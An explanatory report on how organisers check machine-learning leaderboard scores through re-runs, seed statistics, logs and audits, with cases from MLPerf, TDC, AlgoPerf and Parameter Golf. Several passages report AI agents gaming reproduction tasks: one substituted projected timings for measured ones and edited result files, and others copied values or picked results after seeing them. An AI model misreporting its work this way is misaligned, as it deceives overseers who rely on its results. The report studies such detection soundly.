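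Many submissions begin as a copy of someone else's public code (the upstream version). Comparing the two line by line shows which defaults the submitter changed. The submission's own revision history can be just as useful. In one *ReproBridge* case, the released code for the HELIX model did not match the architecture in the paper. An AI agent restored the architecture but kept the batch size and learning rate from the released code. The researchers' system then found another revision in the repository that matched the paper, and a later attempt with that revision's settings reproduced the published results on the two tasks described.

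A comparison with upstream can't reveal values that the submitter inherited unchanged. To see whether these matter, the reviewer has to change them and measure the effect. Liu and colleagues did this with a widely reused component called MIST, which helps other models predict a molecule from its spectrum. The first prediction was correct for 31.75% of molecules when the program processed 24 spectra at a time, but for only 10.73% when it processed them one at a time.

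Batch size should have almost no effect on a trained model's results, but a test with a different batch size exposed a serious problem. After further work, the researchers found a fault in how the code handled the padding that makes spectra in a batch equally long. They also could not reproduce the trained weights from the documented recipe, and the weights' predictions looked consistent with leakage. With newly trained weights and corrected code, accuracy was 3.29%.

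For steps that a paper doesn't describe, *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends implementing at least two defensible versions of each and reporting how much the results vary. This takes a lot of compute if every version needs training. Testing two alternative values for each of ten constants, with three seeds per value, requires 60 runs. Changing one value at a time can also miss combinations that matter, such as batch size with learning rate.

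*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (2026) tested combinations of settings in the code for a model that analyses recordings of brain activity. The released configuration left the location of the pretrained weights blank, and the method scored about as well as a control with random weights. Filling in the location and varying three other settings still did not bring the simpler comparison method close enough to its published scores. Repeating a run with the same seed changed one measure by 3.19 points, so a reviewer could easily mistake a change of that size for the effect of a setting.

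Even if changing a hard-coded value has a large, reliable effect on the score, that shows only that the score depends on the value. It doesn't show whether the submitter tuned the value, copied it from a paper or guessed well.

The remaining method is to alter the task slightly, which should hardly affect a legitimate solution. A reviewer could rename the dataset to defeat a branch that checks its name, or widen one layer slightly to defeat a lookup based on shapes. Liu and colleagues used a similar test to expose a learned shortcut. They trained a classifier to pick the right molecule from a list without seeing the spectrum, and it succeeded 99.66% of the time because the right answers were written in a different format from the others. Once all the molecules had the same format, it succeeded 8.20% of the time. For new methods, they recommend replacing every spectrum with a constant value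 and checking that performance drops.

Altering the task can reveal hard-coded answers even when the reviewer can't read the code. Terminal-Bench later reported that OB-1's developers had stored encrypted solutions in the agent's compiled program, and that it had removed the agent from the leaderboard. Encryption would keep a reviewer from reading those solutions, but they would be of little use on a task altered to need a different answer.

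## How a declared configuration is re-run and judged

An organiser who has a submitter's declaration and code can check the score in several ways. Recomputing it from stored predictions takes seconds, while collecting new test data can take months. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of increasing effort and strength, with Team B's 80% on the leaf benchmark as the example.

| Check | Work for Team B's entry | Faults it catches | Faults it misses |
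|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from the submitted predictions | Compare 1,000 answers with the labels | Arithmetic mistakes, a wrong metric, omitted test items | Predictions from a different model, any kind of tuning |
| Inspect the logs | Read the program's record of the training run | Settings that differ from the declaration, a run that never finished | Edited logs, anything the program didn't record |
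| Run the final configuration with the same seed | 1 training run | A score that the declared settings can't produce | A lucky seed, tuning on the test set, leakage |
| Run it with new seeds | About 10 training runs | A lucky seed | Tuning on the test set, leakage |
| Repeat the whole tuning search | 200 training runs | An understated trial count, a selection rule that wouldn't pick this configuration | Earlier exploration that shaped the search space |
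| Test on new data | Collect and label new photographs | Scores inflated by tuning on the test set or by copied test items | How the submitter found the configuration |

No single check is enough. Team B's classifier might do well on new photographs even if the team trained it with a different learning rate from the one declared, and only the logs or a re-run would show this.

A faithful re-run on the same test set also reproduces any inflation in the score that came from tuning on that set. If Team B had chosen its configuration using the test photographs and its classifier's true accuracy were 78.5%, the re-run would still give about 80%. Using new seeds would remove only the part of the inflation that came from a lucky seed.

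Repeating the search tests whether the declaration is accurate. If Team B had declared 20 trials but run 200, a new search of 20 trials would usually end with a lower validation score. One repeat is weak evidence because search results also vary by chance, which is one reason AlgoPerf runs each search five times.

New data can reveal inflation from tuning on the test set, but the test has to be large. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point inflation could not be distinguished from sampling error. The new photographs may also be harder than the old ones, so it is better to test several entries on them and look for one whose score drops more than the others.

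### The steps of a re-run

The reviewer first fixes the code version, usually with a commit hash, and then the environment, meaning the hardware and software libraries. A container image, a file that packages a program with its libraries, records most of the software. For example, the chip maker AMD publishes instructions for repeating one of its results on MLPerf, a benchmark of training speed. The instructions list the container image to download, the dataset, the model and the target score. Without this information, a re-run may not start. *ReproBridge*, which tested AI agents on repeating published experiments, describes an agent that could not install a compatible set of image-processing libraries on its hardware. A later agent that received the working library versions ran all six blocked measurements.

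Next, the reviewer enters the declared values and lists every setting that the declaration leaves open. *ReproBridge* required its human verifiers to settle unspecified seeds and repetitions before they looked at any scores, and barred them from adjusting the procedure or repeating valid runs until the result approached the published value. This is a sensible rule for any re-run, because a reviewer who keeps trying until the numbers agree is doing their own hyperparameter search. Where the paper and the code conflicted, the verifiers followed the paper. On a leaderboard, the reviewer should follow the declaration and report the conflict.

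Before training, it is worth checking that the data loaded correctly. In one *ReproBridge* case, the original paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The model's loss was 8.898 with this fault and 2.288 without it, compared with 2.303 in the paper.

The reviewer then trains the model and scores it, preferably with the organisers' scoring code. It is easy to compute the wrong quantity. One agent in the *ReproBridge* tests reported the sum of four distances, 60, instead of their average, 15. Even a submitter's own instructions can mislead. AMD gives the target for its language-model task as a ROUGE-2 score of 0.925, but *Benchmark Suite Results* from MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, lists a cross-entropy of 0.925 for the same task in version 5.0. Higher is better for ROUGE-2, which measures overlap between texts, but lower is better for cross-entropy,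 which measures prediction error.

If the re-run produces a score, the last step is to compare it with the declared one. *ReproBridge*'s human verifiers tried to repeat 1,463 measurements from 36 papers. They got compatible results for 70.3% and incompatible ones for 12.5%. Another 12.7% failed because of missing files, software conflicts or faulty code, and 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access. A leaderboard should record these outcomes separately, because a run that produces no score is not evidence that the declared score is wrong.

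### How close the scores should be

Suppose a submitter declares a mean score of 72.0 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds. A reviewer runs the same configuration with new seeds and gets a mean of 71.5. Whether half a point is a lot depends on how much the two means would differ by chance. If both sets of runs vary equally, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

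Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, n₁ is the number of seeds the submitter used, and n₂ is the number the reviewer used. If each used ten seeds, the standard error is 0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 0.134, so the gap of 0.5 is about 3.7 standard errors.

| Reviewer's seeds | Standard error of the difference | Gap of 0.5 in standard errors | Chance of a gap at least this large from seeds alone |
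|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.6 | About 15% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.5 | About 3% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 3.7 | About 0.5% |

The last column accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from ten scores. With ten new seeds, chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap. With three, the reviewer has reason to be suspicious and should run more. A single new run isn't enough to tell whether the gap is due to chance, although it would reveal a gap of several points.

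An organiser who checks many entries needs a stricter threshold. If honest entries fail a test 5% of the time, about five out of 100 honest submitters will be wrongly suspected. The organiser can avoid this by running three seeds for a first check and ten seeds only for entries that look doubtful.

The threshold also has to reflect how much each method's score varies between runs. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann et al., 2025) reports five runs each of several methods for predicting whether chemicals are toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random forest's overall score typically deviated from its median by 0.001, and a language model's by 0.033. A difference of 0.02 would therefore be alarming for the random forest but unremarkable for the language model. Even fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical score. The paper attributes small differences between its scores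 and those on its leaderboard to hardware and other parts of the computing system.

A difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. *ReproBridge* handles this with a minimum tolerance. Five people each repeat the measurement, and the accepted interval extends on either side of their mean by the larger of two amounts:

2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5), or 1% of the mean

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the five results, and 2.776 is the multiplier for a 95% interval based on five observations. Suppose five reviewers each run ten seeds and their means average 71.5. Means of ten seeds should have a standard deviation of about 0.3/√10, or 0.095, so the first amount is about 0.29. The second amount is larger, at 0.715, so the interval runs from about 70.8 to 72.2, and the declared 72.0 passes.

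The same half-point gap thus fails one reasonable test and passes another. *ReproBridge*'s tolerance suits its purpose of testing whether people can repeat an experiment from the released materials, but it is too loose for a leaderboard where a few tenths of a point separate the top entries.

### When the declared score is the best of ten

The submitter's 72.0 might be the highest of ten scores rather than their mean. If the true mean is 71.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the best of ten seeds will average about 71.96. A reviewer's mean of 71.5 is then expected, and the code and settings may be accurate.

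Re-running the winning seed would give about 72.0 again and make the score look sound. A run with a new seed would probably score lower, because it has only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the original ten. The declaration is false if the submitter called 72.0 a mean. It is accurate if the submitter disclosed that 72.0 was the best of ten, but the score still overstates what a user should expect from one run.

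To check a best-of-ten score, the reviewer can compare it with the best of ten new runs. *ReproBridge* likewise treats a mean over several seeds, or a best-of-N score, as one observation of that statistic. But best-of-ten scores are noisy, and in this example the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.25. Asking for all ten original scores and using their mean on the leaderboard is simpler. Ebner and colleagues avoided the problem on their own leaderboard by entering the run with the median score out of five.

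### When the right number comes from the wrong experiment

A gap of 3.7 standard errors shows that something differs between the two sets of runs, but not what. It could be an undeclared constant, a different library version or a mistake by the reviewer. *ReproBridge* expresses the possibilities as

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the score from a re-run, and μ is the average score the stated experiment would give. D is the shift caused by departing from that experiment, and ε is random variation. Running more seeds reduces the uncertainty from ε but doesn't reduce D. If a reviewer uses the wrong preprocessing in all ten runs, the mean will be precise but still off by the shift that the preprocessing caused.

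Conversely, a run can depart from the stated experiment and still give a compatible score. In one *ReproBridge* case, an agent had to time a pass through the training data. It replaced its measurements with projections for the full dataset, in one instance reporting 206 seconds after measuring 32.5. Both the measured and the projected times fell within the accepted intervals, so the interval check could not detect the substitution. The records showed that the agent had edited the result files after the program finished.

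Four AI models attempted 1,029 measurements each from the authors' released code, and 3,473 of their results were numerically compatible. An AI auditor, Codex, then examined the code and logs and rejected 330 of the compatible results (9.5%). Its reasons included that a model had copied a value instead of measuring it, changed the measuring method, or chosen which result to report after seeing the values.

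The exact rate is uncertain because a second auditor, Claude, rejected only 164 of the same results. Two people reviewed a sample of 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had missed eight of these and Claude had missed 15, and each had wrongly rejected four valid outcomes. The agents could also see the published scores they were supposed to reproduce, which may have encouraged some of the shortcuts. Human reviewers might behave differently, but they usually know the published scores too.

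Better instructions helped a great deal. When other agents received a package with repaired code, a working environment, launch scripts for each experiment and a guide to the settings, Codex rejected only about 1% of their compatible results. A reviewer should keep the evidence along with the score. *ReproBridge*'s human verifiers had to link every score to the starting code version, their edits, the hardware, the settings and seeds, the raw output and the calculation that produced the final number.

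### MLPerf Training

Re-running every entry is impractical when each one needs a large and expensive machine. MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. Its organisers check entries mainly through logs, source code and review by competitors. According to MLCommons, the submitters to version 6.0, released in June 2026, included Google, NVIDIA and Oracle. These companies have a commercial interest in finding faults in each other's entries.

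Training time is the number of passes through the data multiplied by the time per pass. Faster hardware shortens each pass, but a better learning rate can reduce the number of passes on any hardware. MLPerf's Closed division is meant to compare hardware and software, so every submitter has to train the same model and can change only certain hyperparameters. According to AMD, submitters could change three in one version 5.1 task: the batch size, the learning rate and the number of warm-up examples. MLCommons's draft rules for a related science benchmark include a table of the hyperparameters submitters can change and the values allowed. For example, the points at which the learning rate falls must be a list of positive integers. In MLPerf's Open division, submitters can change the hyperparameters and optimiser freely.

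Submitters declare their settings through logs and code. MLPerf's submission rules require them to check their training logs with a verification script. Their source code must also be detailed enough for a reviewer to verify the hyperparameters, optimiser, starting weights, data order and evaluation method. These rules cover the final configuration but don't require submitters to report how many others they tried.

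A submission might reach the target in suspiciously few passes because of luck or a hidden change to the training method. To detect this, the organisers use reference convergence points, which record how quickly the official implementation reaches the target with given settings. The rules call for these points 12 weeks before submissions are due. The computer maker Dell Technologies explains that the checking software treats the reference's number of passes as a lower limit. If a run needs fewer passes than the reference with the same hyperparameters, MLCommons adjusts its time upward. For example, if the reference normally needs ten passes and a submission finishes in nine, taking 45 minutes, the adjusted time would be 50 minutes.

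This removes the benefit of unusually fast convergence, even when it is genuine. It doesn't detect code that makes each pass faster by skipping required work, so reviewers still have to read the code. To further reduce the effect of luck, MLCommons requires several runs per task, discards the fastest and slowest, and averages the rest. For one version, Dell lists 40 runs for medical image segmentation but only three for a large language model, where the result would be the middle run. MLCommons estimates that the remaining variation is about ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for others.

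### Review and borrowing by competitors

Each MLPerf submitter must review at least one other submission. A reviewer who finds a fault must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. The review committee then decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise it votes, with each submitting organisation having one vote, even on objections to its own entry. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, which is reasonable given the variation between runs. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so the public can't tell which objections it considered and rejected.

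During the review, submitters can also borrow hyperparameters from each other, since they can see all the submitted code and results. A company whose system needed 12 passes may find that a competitor reached the target in 10 with a different learning rate. In the rules' sample timetable, submitters must declare any planned borrowing by the Monday 17 days after the submission deadline, and final code is due at 1 p.m. that Wednesday. In slides on the benchmark's early rounds, Mattson (2020) reported that "borrowing works" and that hyperparameters transfer surprisingly well between systems of similar scale.

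Letting competitors borrow each other's declared hyperparameters reduces the unfairness of unequal tuning without anyone having to count trials. A company that can afford a long search can't keep the whole advantage, because its rivals can use the settings it finds. This rule makes sense when the aim is to compare machines, but it would be strange in a contest between training methods, where finding good settings is part of the achievement. Borrowing also gives competitors a reason to run a rival's settings. If those settings perform much worse than in the original logs, the competitor has grounds to ask why.

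Outsiders can repeat only some entries. For systems that are not yet generally available, submitters may use private software and identify it only by a checksum, a short code calculated from a file. An outsider can use the checksum to confirm that a copy of the software is identical to the submitter's, but can't repeat the entry without a copy.

### Verified and unverified entries on TabArena

Organisers can re-run at least part of a submission when the tasks are smaller. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data, which started with 16 models and 51 datasets. Submitters must provide results, code and a description of the model, and confirm that they used the test data appropriately and did not manipulate the results. They can then ask for verification.

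If they don't, the maintainers check that the required information is present and add the results to a separate leaderboard without recomputing anything. If they do, the maintainers review the code and try to reproduce the results on a random sample of outer folds (divisions of a dataset into training and test data) from different datasets. Entries that pass appear on the main leaderboard. TabArena uses 30 outer folds for each dataset with fewer than 2,500 samples and nine for every other dataset.

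A random sample is good at detecting widespread problems. If a tenth of an entry's results were false and the maintainers checked 20 folds, they would have about an 88% chance of including at least one false result. If only one result in a hundred were false, the chance would be about 18%. A few false results would also have less effect on the overall ranking.

Sampling makes it more practical to repeat the tuning search. For most models, TabArena's standard procedure tries one default configuration and 200 random ones, then chooses among them using validation data. Each configuration can take up to an hour per fold, so repeating a full search on one fold could take up to 201 hours of computing. The organisers' experiments took about 15 years of computing time, but they ran many in parallel to finish sooner. They saved every model's validation and test predictions, so anyone can recompute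 the scores without training any models.

The separate leaderboard is a sensible compromise because researchers can publish quickly and readers can see which scores the maintainers have tested. But someone who copies a score into a paper could easily leave out whether it was tested. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* address this by requiring anyone who compares MLPerf results to state when some are verified and others are not.

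### The Tox21 leaderboard

Ebner and colleagues require verification for every submission to their 2025 leaderboard for Tox21, a 2015 challenge in which models predict 12 toxic effects of chemical compounds. Submitters provide a commit hash, a public page that runs the model, and a description of the model, its training data and its environment. The page's code repository must contain everything needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

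The leaderboard's software sends 647 test compounds to the model and calculates the score from its predictions. It rejects any entry with missing predictions, so a submitter can't raise the score by leaving out difficult compounds. The score remains preliminary until the administrators confirm that the information is complete and the training is reproducible. Ebner and colleagues do not specify whether the administrators retrain every model or only check that it could be retrained.

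Central scoring rules out arithmetic mistakes and differences in the metric, but the submitter still controls the program that produces the predictions. If the submitter had the test labels, the program could return stored answers and get a high score. The administrators could detect this by rebuilding the model from the submitted code, using only the training data, and comparing its predictions with the ones the leaderboard received.

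## What independent re-runs of leaderboard entries have found

The Therapeutics Data Commons (TDC) hosts 22 leaderboards for models that predict how a drug will behave in the body, such as how well the gut absorbs it or whether it harms the liver. Submitters send in their results, and TDC does not systematically check that the code for high-ranking entries is available and works. The test data, including the answers, are public.

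Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, examined the top three models on every TDC leaderboard. This came to only ten models because many appeared on several leaderboards. The auditors worked as outside users, with only the paper, the public code and the installation instructions. They did not contact the developers or ask anyone for a fix.

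They checked the models in stages and dropped any model that failed one. They first installed each model and tried to reproduce its score on the leaderboard where it ranked highest, accepting small differences as long as its rank stayed the same. They then looked for test molecules in the training data, read the papers and code to see how the developers had tuned each model, and re-scored the remaining models.

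Three of the ten models passed every stage:

| Outcome | Models | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| No code | CFA | Broken links on TDC's website and in the paper |
| Installation failed | ADMETrix, SimGCN | Instructions that didn't give a compatible set of library versions |
| Installed but crashed | ZairaChem | Core libraries that didn't work together |
| Leakage | MiniMol | Test molecules in the data used for pretraining |
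| Tuning on test data | GradientBoost, XGBoost | Test molecules in the validation set |
| Passed | CaliciBoost, MapLight, MapLight + GNN | Scores close to the published ones on most leaderboards |

### What the failures show

Four of the seven failures are not evidence of inflated scores. CFA held first place on two leaderboards, and its scores may be accurate, but nobody can test them because the link is dead. Old installation instructions can also stop working when the libraries they depend on change. Koleiev and colleagues think the developers could have solved many of these problems if asked, but the auditors did not ask because they wanted to know whether an ordinary user could run the best-ranked models. The audit is therefore a good test of usability but a poor test of whether the four scores were right.

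MiniMol, which ranked first on seven leaderboards, had a more serious failure, though the effect on its scores is unknown. Its developers pretrained it on about six million molecules and said they had first removed every molecule in TDC's test sets. The auditors repeated this filtering by comparing the text codes that chemists use to write down molecules. The same molecule can have several codes, for example if one record specifies its three-dimensional arrangement and another doesn't. The drug danazol stayed in the pretraining data for this reason.

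The auditors stopped evaluating MiniMol at this point, so they did not measure how much the leak helped. More than half of the pretraining data came from quantum-chemistry calculations, which don't contain the labels for TDC's tasks. A model probably benefits less from seeing a test molecule in that data than from seeing it with its correct label.

The auditors measured inflation only for GradientBoost and XGBoost, both by the same developer. Before tuning, the code pooled all the data and split them again at random, with a hard-coded seed of 42, so some of TDC's test molecules ended up in the validation set. The developer trained the final models on the correct data, so the test molecules influenced only the choice of hyperparameters. After the auditors corrected the split, GradientBoost fell from first place to third on its leaderboard, and XGBoost fell from second to eighth.

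The auditors found this fault by reading the code. An ordinary re-run would have missed it.

### The models that passed

When re-run, MapLight kept its rank on 11 of the 22 leaderboards, rose on four and fell on seven, sharply on one of them. MapLight + GNN, which adds features from a neural network, kept its rank on 13, rose on five and fell on four, also sharply on one. Most of the reproduced scores were within 0.01 of the published ones.

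Both models' sharp drops were on the leaderboard for bioavailability, the share of a dose that reaches the bloodstream. The auditors suspect that TDC changed this dataset without announcing it. TDC doesn't give its datasets version numbers or checksums, so an outsider can't tell whether the data changed or the original scores were too high.

CaliciBoost covers a single leaderboard, on which the auditors measured an average error of 0.271, compared with the published 0.256. The gap is 2.5 times the larger of the two reported margins of variation, so it's unlikely to be just noise between runs. CaliciBoost still passed because it stayed in first place. When re-runs are judged by rank, a model with a clear lead can have a larger increase in error and still pass than one whose rivals are close behind.

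A reproduced rank also applies only to TDC's one fixed division of the data, so an auditor could reproduce every TDC score exactly and still not know which model is best. In *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET*, Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) compared eleven methods on the same 22 datasets, scoring each method 250 times per dataset with ten ways of grouping the molecules, five folds and five seeds. When they used only one fold and one seed, the method with the best average rank was the same as in the full comparison in only 37.2% of cases.

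### Tuning on TDC's public test sets

Koleiev and colleagues also tested how far a submitter could climb the leaderboard by tuning on the public test data. Some of the auditors work for Receptor.AI, a company that builds models of this kind, and they used their own models, which are sets of decision trees that make predictions from numerical descriptions of a molecule.

The team first chose which groups of descriptions to include and then tuned the hyperparameters. For the honest version, it made both choices by cross-validation on the training data, which means repeatedly holding out a fifth of the data and scoring the model on it. For the overfitted version, it used the test set instead. The table shows some of the results:

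| Leaderboard | Measure | Honest score | Overfitted score | Honest rank | Overfitted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | AUROC | 0.860 | 0.942 | 16 | 2 |
| Mutations in bacteria | AUROC | 0.842 | 0.872 | 10 | 1 |
| Breakdown by the enzyme CYP2D6 | AUPRC | 0.684 | 0.757 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearance by liver microsomes | Spearman | 0.554 | 0.631 | 14 | 1 |
| Clearance by liver cells | Spearman | 0.335 | 0.441 | 16 | 6 |
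| Bioavailability | AUROC | 0.674 | 0.715 | 21 | 21 |
| Volume of distribution | Spearman | 0.495 | 0.491 | 11 | 13 |

All three measures reward a model for putting the molecules in the right order, and a perfect score is 1.

The honest models reached the top three on two leaderboards, while the overfitted models did so on ten and came first on five of them. Across all 22 leaderboards, the overfitted version ranked higher on 14, the same on six and lower on one. The remaining result, for another CYP2D6 task, is inconsistent because the published table gives the overfitted model a lower score but a better rank.

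These gains are much larger than the average gains of up to 2.8 percentage points that Fregonara and colleagues found with random searches, although the two groups used different measures. The TDC auditors used a search that learned from each test score. TDC's test sets can also be very small. After Fredsgaard and colleagues cleaned the data, the smallest dataset had 475 compounds. TDC holds out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave about 95 test compounds.

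The honest ranks are probably slightly better than a strictly honest procedure would have produced, because two of the auditors' decisions depended on test results. For each leaderboard, they reported the best rank among three versions of the model: untuned, with chosen descriptions, and fully tuned. They also skipped the last step when a model had already reached first place.

The experiment does not show that the leading TDC teams tuned on the test data. MapLight reached the top three on 17 leaderboards using the same set of descriptions every time, which would be hard to achieve by fitting each test set separately. But its developers don't disclose how they chose those descriptions. If they compared several options by test score, the audit would not have detected it.

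### The AlgoPerf competition

Organisers can avoid many of the installation problems that TDC's auditors had by standardising the software in advance and running the entries themselves. The first AlgoPerf competition, which ranked training algorithms by speed, did this. When it opened in November 2023, MLCommons planned to use computing power from Google to score the top submissions, along with promising ones from teams with fewer resources. MLCommons later posted a notice in its code repository that submitters no longer had to report their own results.

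Ten teams sent in 18 submissions, of which MLCommons counts 15 as scorable. The organisers ran these 15 and two baselines on 14 workloads. Under the ruleset that allowed outside tuning, they gave each algorithm five trials per workload and repeated the whole search five times. Each repeat is called a study. The number of runs was:

- with outside tuning, 11 algorithms × 14 workloads × 5 trials × 5 studies = 3,850
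- with self-tuning, 6 algorithms × 14 workloads × 5 studies = 420

Kasimbeg and colleagues put the total at about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors, or more than five and a half years on a single machine. The average entry under the outside-tuning ruleset took 3,469 hours. The organisers had cut the number of trials from 20 to five before the submission deadline. With 20 trials, they would have needed 15,400 runs for that ruleset alone.

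Distributed Shampoo, submitted by a team from Meta, won the ruleset with outside tuning:

| Entry | Score | Average gain in training speed over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.778 | 27.9% |
| Schedule Free AdamW | 0.708 | 26.6% |
| Generalized Adam | 0.638 | 10.9% |
| Cyclic LR | 0.630 | 10.7% |
| NadamP | 0.591 | 3.4% |
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.472 | 24.3% |

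Distributed Shampoo won because it trained most of the eight main workloads reliably, though it was the fastest on only two. CASPR Adaptive was almost as fast on average but came eighth because it earned a valid time on only four. Under self-tuning, a version of Schedule Free AdamW was the only entry to beat the baseline, by about 8%.

### Entries that reached the target only sometimes

The repeated studies made the most difference on a workload that trains the image-recognition network ResNet-50. An entry needed to reach the target in at least three of its five studies to get a valid time, and only Generalized Adam did. Distributed Shampoo, NadamP and the baseline each reached the target at least once but narrowly missed it in their other studies.

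Under self-reporting, the teams behind these entries could have submitted a successful run and truthfully said that their algorithm reached the target. If an algorithm succeeds in 40% of studies, a submitter who runs five and reports the best has a 92% chance of reporting a success. An organiser who requires at least three successes in five has only a 32% chance of recording one for the same algorithm.

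A strict target can also exaggerate small differences, because an entry that just misses it scores the same on that workload as one that fails completely. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking without ResNet-50, Generalized Adam dropped from third place to sixth, although Distributed Shampoo still won.

### Making the runs comparable

The organisers had to make sure an entry didn't win just because its software framework (JAX or PyTorch) ran faster. Matching the default settings made the two versions of each workload perform the same calculation, but one could still take much longer than the other.

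One speech-recognition workload ran twice as fast in PyTorch as in JAX because PyTorch included a specialised routine for that type of network, so the organisers added a similar routine to JAX. PyTorch was much slower on other workloads until the organisers adopted its new compiler, which translates a program into more efficient code. Most tutorials implied that users should compile only the model, but also compiling the calculation of its error sped up several workloads dramatically. PyTorch also starts a separate process for each graphics processor, and each process would have loaded its own copy of the data. The organisers instead had one process load the data and pass them to the others, which added a little time.

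On the advert-click workload, PyTorch initially took 68% longer than JAX, but after these and other changes it took 10% less time. Across the eight main workloads, the remaining differences were at most about 12% in either direction.

A 12% difference is larger than the 8% margin by which Schedule Free AdamW won under self-tuning, and that entry used PyTorch while the baseline used JAX. But the differences partly cancel out over the eight workloads, with JAX about 2.5% faster on average, so the choice of framework probably doesn't explain the win.

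Some people who entered the competition also helped score it or report its results. Priya Kasimbeg, who led the scoring, was also on the Google team that submitted Generalized Adam and NadamP. Mike Rabbat was an author of both the results paper and the winning entry. To limit such conflicts, MLCommons paid a prize only if a team unconnected to the working group's chairs also beat the baseline. Distributed Shampoo's team won $25,000, but there was no prize for self-tuning. Anyone can download the submissions and training logs from MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page and check the scores.

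The organisers had planned to check performance on separate test data, but dropped the test targets to keep the scoring simple. The result for each workload is therefore the time an algorithm took to reach a target on the validation data, which they also used to pick its fastest trial.

### Parameter Golf and its seed policy

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest in the spring of 2026 had far more entries than AlgoPerf, but each took much less compute to run. Participants had to train a language model in under ten minutes on eight GPUs and fit the model and its code into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of a fixed validation text, so lower was better. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions. OpenAI also says it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard.

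The contest rules, hosted on the documentation site Mintlify, allowed participants to tune the Adam optimiser's settings over a series of runs and to search for better architectures. They did not allow brute-force searches over seeds, such as running thousands of seeds and picking the best without disclosing it.

This distinction is sensible because a lucky seed's advantage disappears when someone retrains the model with another seed. Without the rule, participants with the most computing power could also have used it to get better scores without having better ideas.

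The rule is hard to enforce from a submission alone. According to Mintlify's copy of the record rules, a new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error), and submitters had to include enough training logs to show this at p < 0.01. An entry whose true improvement was exactly 0.005 nats would pass such a test only about once in 100 attempts. Entries that only made the same calculations run faster were exempt from the test.

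Several logs are much better evidence than one, but a dishonest submitter could run many seeds and submit only the best logs. The best three of 1,000 seeds would average about three standard deviations better than a typical run. They would also be unusually close together, making the improvement look even more certain. Only a re-run with new seeds would expose this.

The organisers may also have relaxed the statistical standard. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard*, project collaborator cocohearts proposed adding six entries accepted at p < 0.25. Under that standard, an entry whose true improvement exactly equalled the required margin would pass one time in four. The proposal left out three other entries because of doubts about their validity or origin.

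### Copied ideas and unverified scores

Most participants used AI coding agents, which made it quick to build on other people's entries, and many submissions were small changes to a leading entry. OpenAI reports that when a submission broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied its idea and developed it further. At times hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, too many for the organisers to read, so they built a bot with OpenAI's coding agent Codex to flag suspicious ones for human review.

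Under the rules, OpenAI would not automatically verify every submission but would check the top entries over time. The rules required every participant to provide complete run logs as the primary means of verification. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) collects the public record of submissions. Of 1,810 submissions, 61 had a score verified by OpenAI, 332 had no usable score, and most of the rest had only a score reported by the participant.

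The best verified score by the deadline was 1.058, down from the starting model's 1.2244. A few participants reported scores below 1.0, but OpenAI had verified none of these. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with scores below 0.9 because they suspected validation data had leaked into the models. This filter is crude because an entry that broke the rules and scored 0.95 would stay in their analysis, which compares the average scores of submissions with and without each technique. If agents had copied an invalid trick into dozens of such entries, the trick would look effective.

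A verified score still depends on the evaluation code. Late in the contest, participants corrected an error in how that code handled the beginnings of documents, which had biased some scores. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a benchmark's official evaluation loop reveals future information to the models. Re-running an entry with the same loop would repeat the flaw.

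### Cost and coverage

The three cases differ in who paid for the work and how much of it they covered:

| | TDC audit | AlgoPerf | Parameter Golf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the re-runs | Outside researchers, on their own machines | The organisers, with computing power from Google | OpenAI |
| What they re-ran | Ten leading models, of which three passed every stage | 15 submissions and two baselines, including the tuning search | The entries on the record leaderboard |
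| What went unchecked | Lower-ranked models, and the scores of four models that would not run | Tuning before submission, and performance on separate test data | Most other submissions, and the effect of tuning on the validation text |

Parameter Golf's participants also received help with their own computing costs. OpenAI credits the cloud company Runpod with sponsoring $1 million of this help, although the contest's rules had named OpenAI as the sponsor.

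Computing power was the main constraint for AlgoPerf. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend three studies instead of five in future rounds, which would cut the computation by 40%. They think three studies would still give reliable results.

The bottleneck in checking Parameter Golf submissions was the time people needed to read them. The rules limited training to ten minutes and evaluation to another ten, so running all 61 verified entries once would take at most about 20 hours on one machine. Running all 1,810 submissions would take about 600 hours, less than a fifth of what AlgoPerf used for an average entry with outside tuning, though Parameter Golf's hardware was newer. OpenAI could probably have afforded to re-run everything, but that would not have revealed which scores came from ideas that broke the rules.

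## Declaring the settings used to test language models and agents

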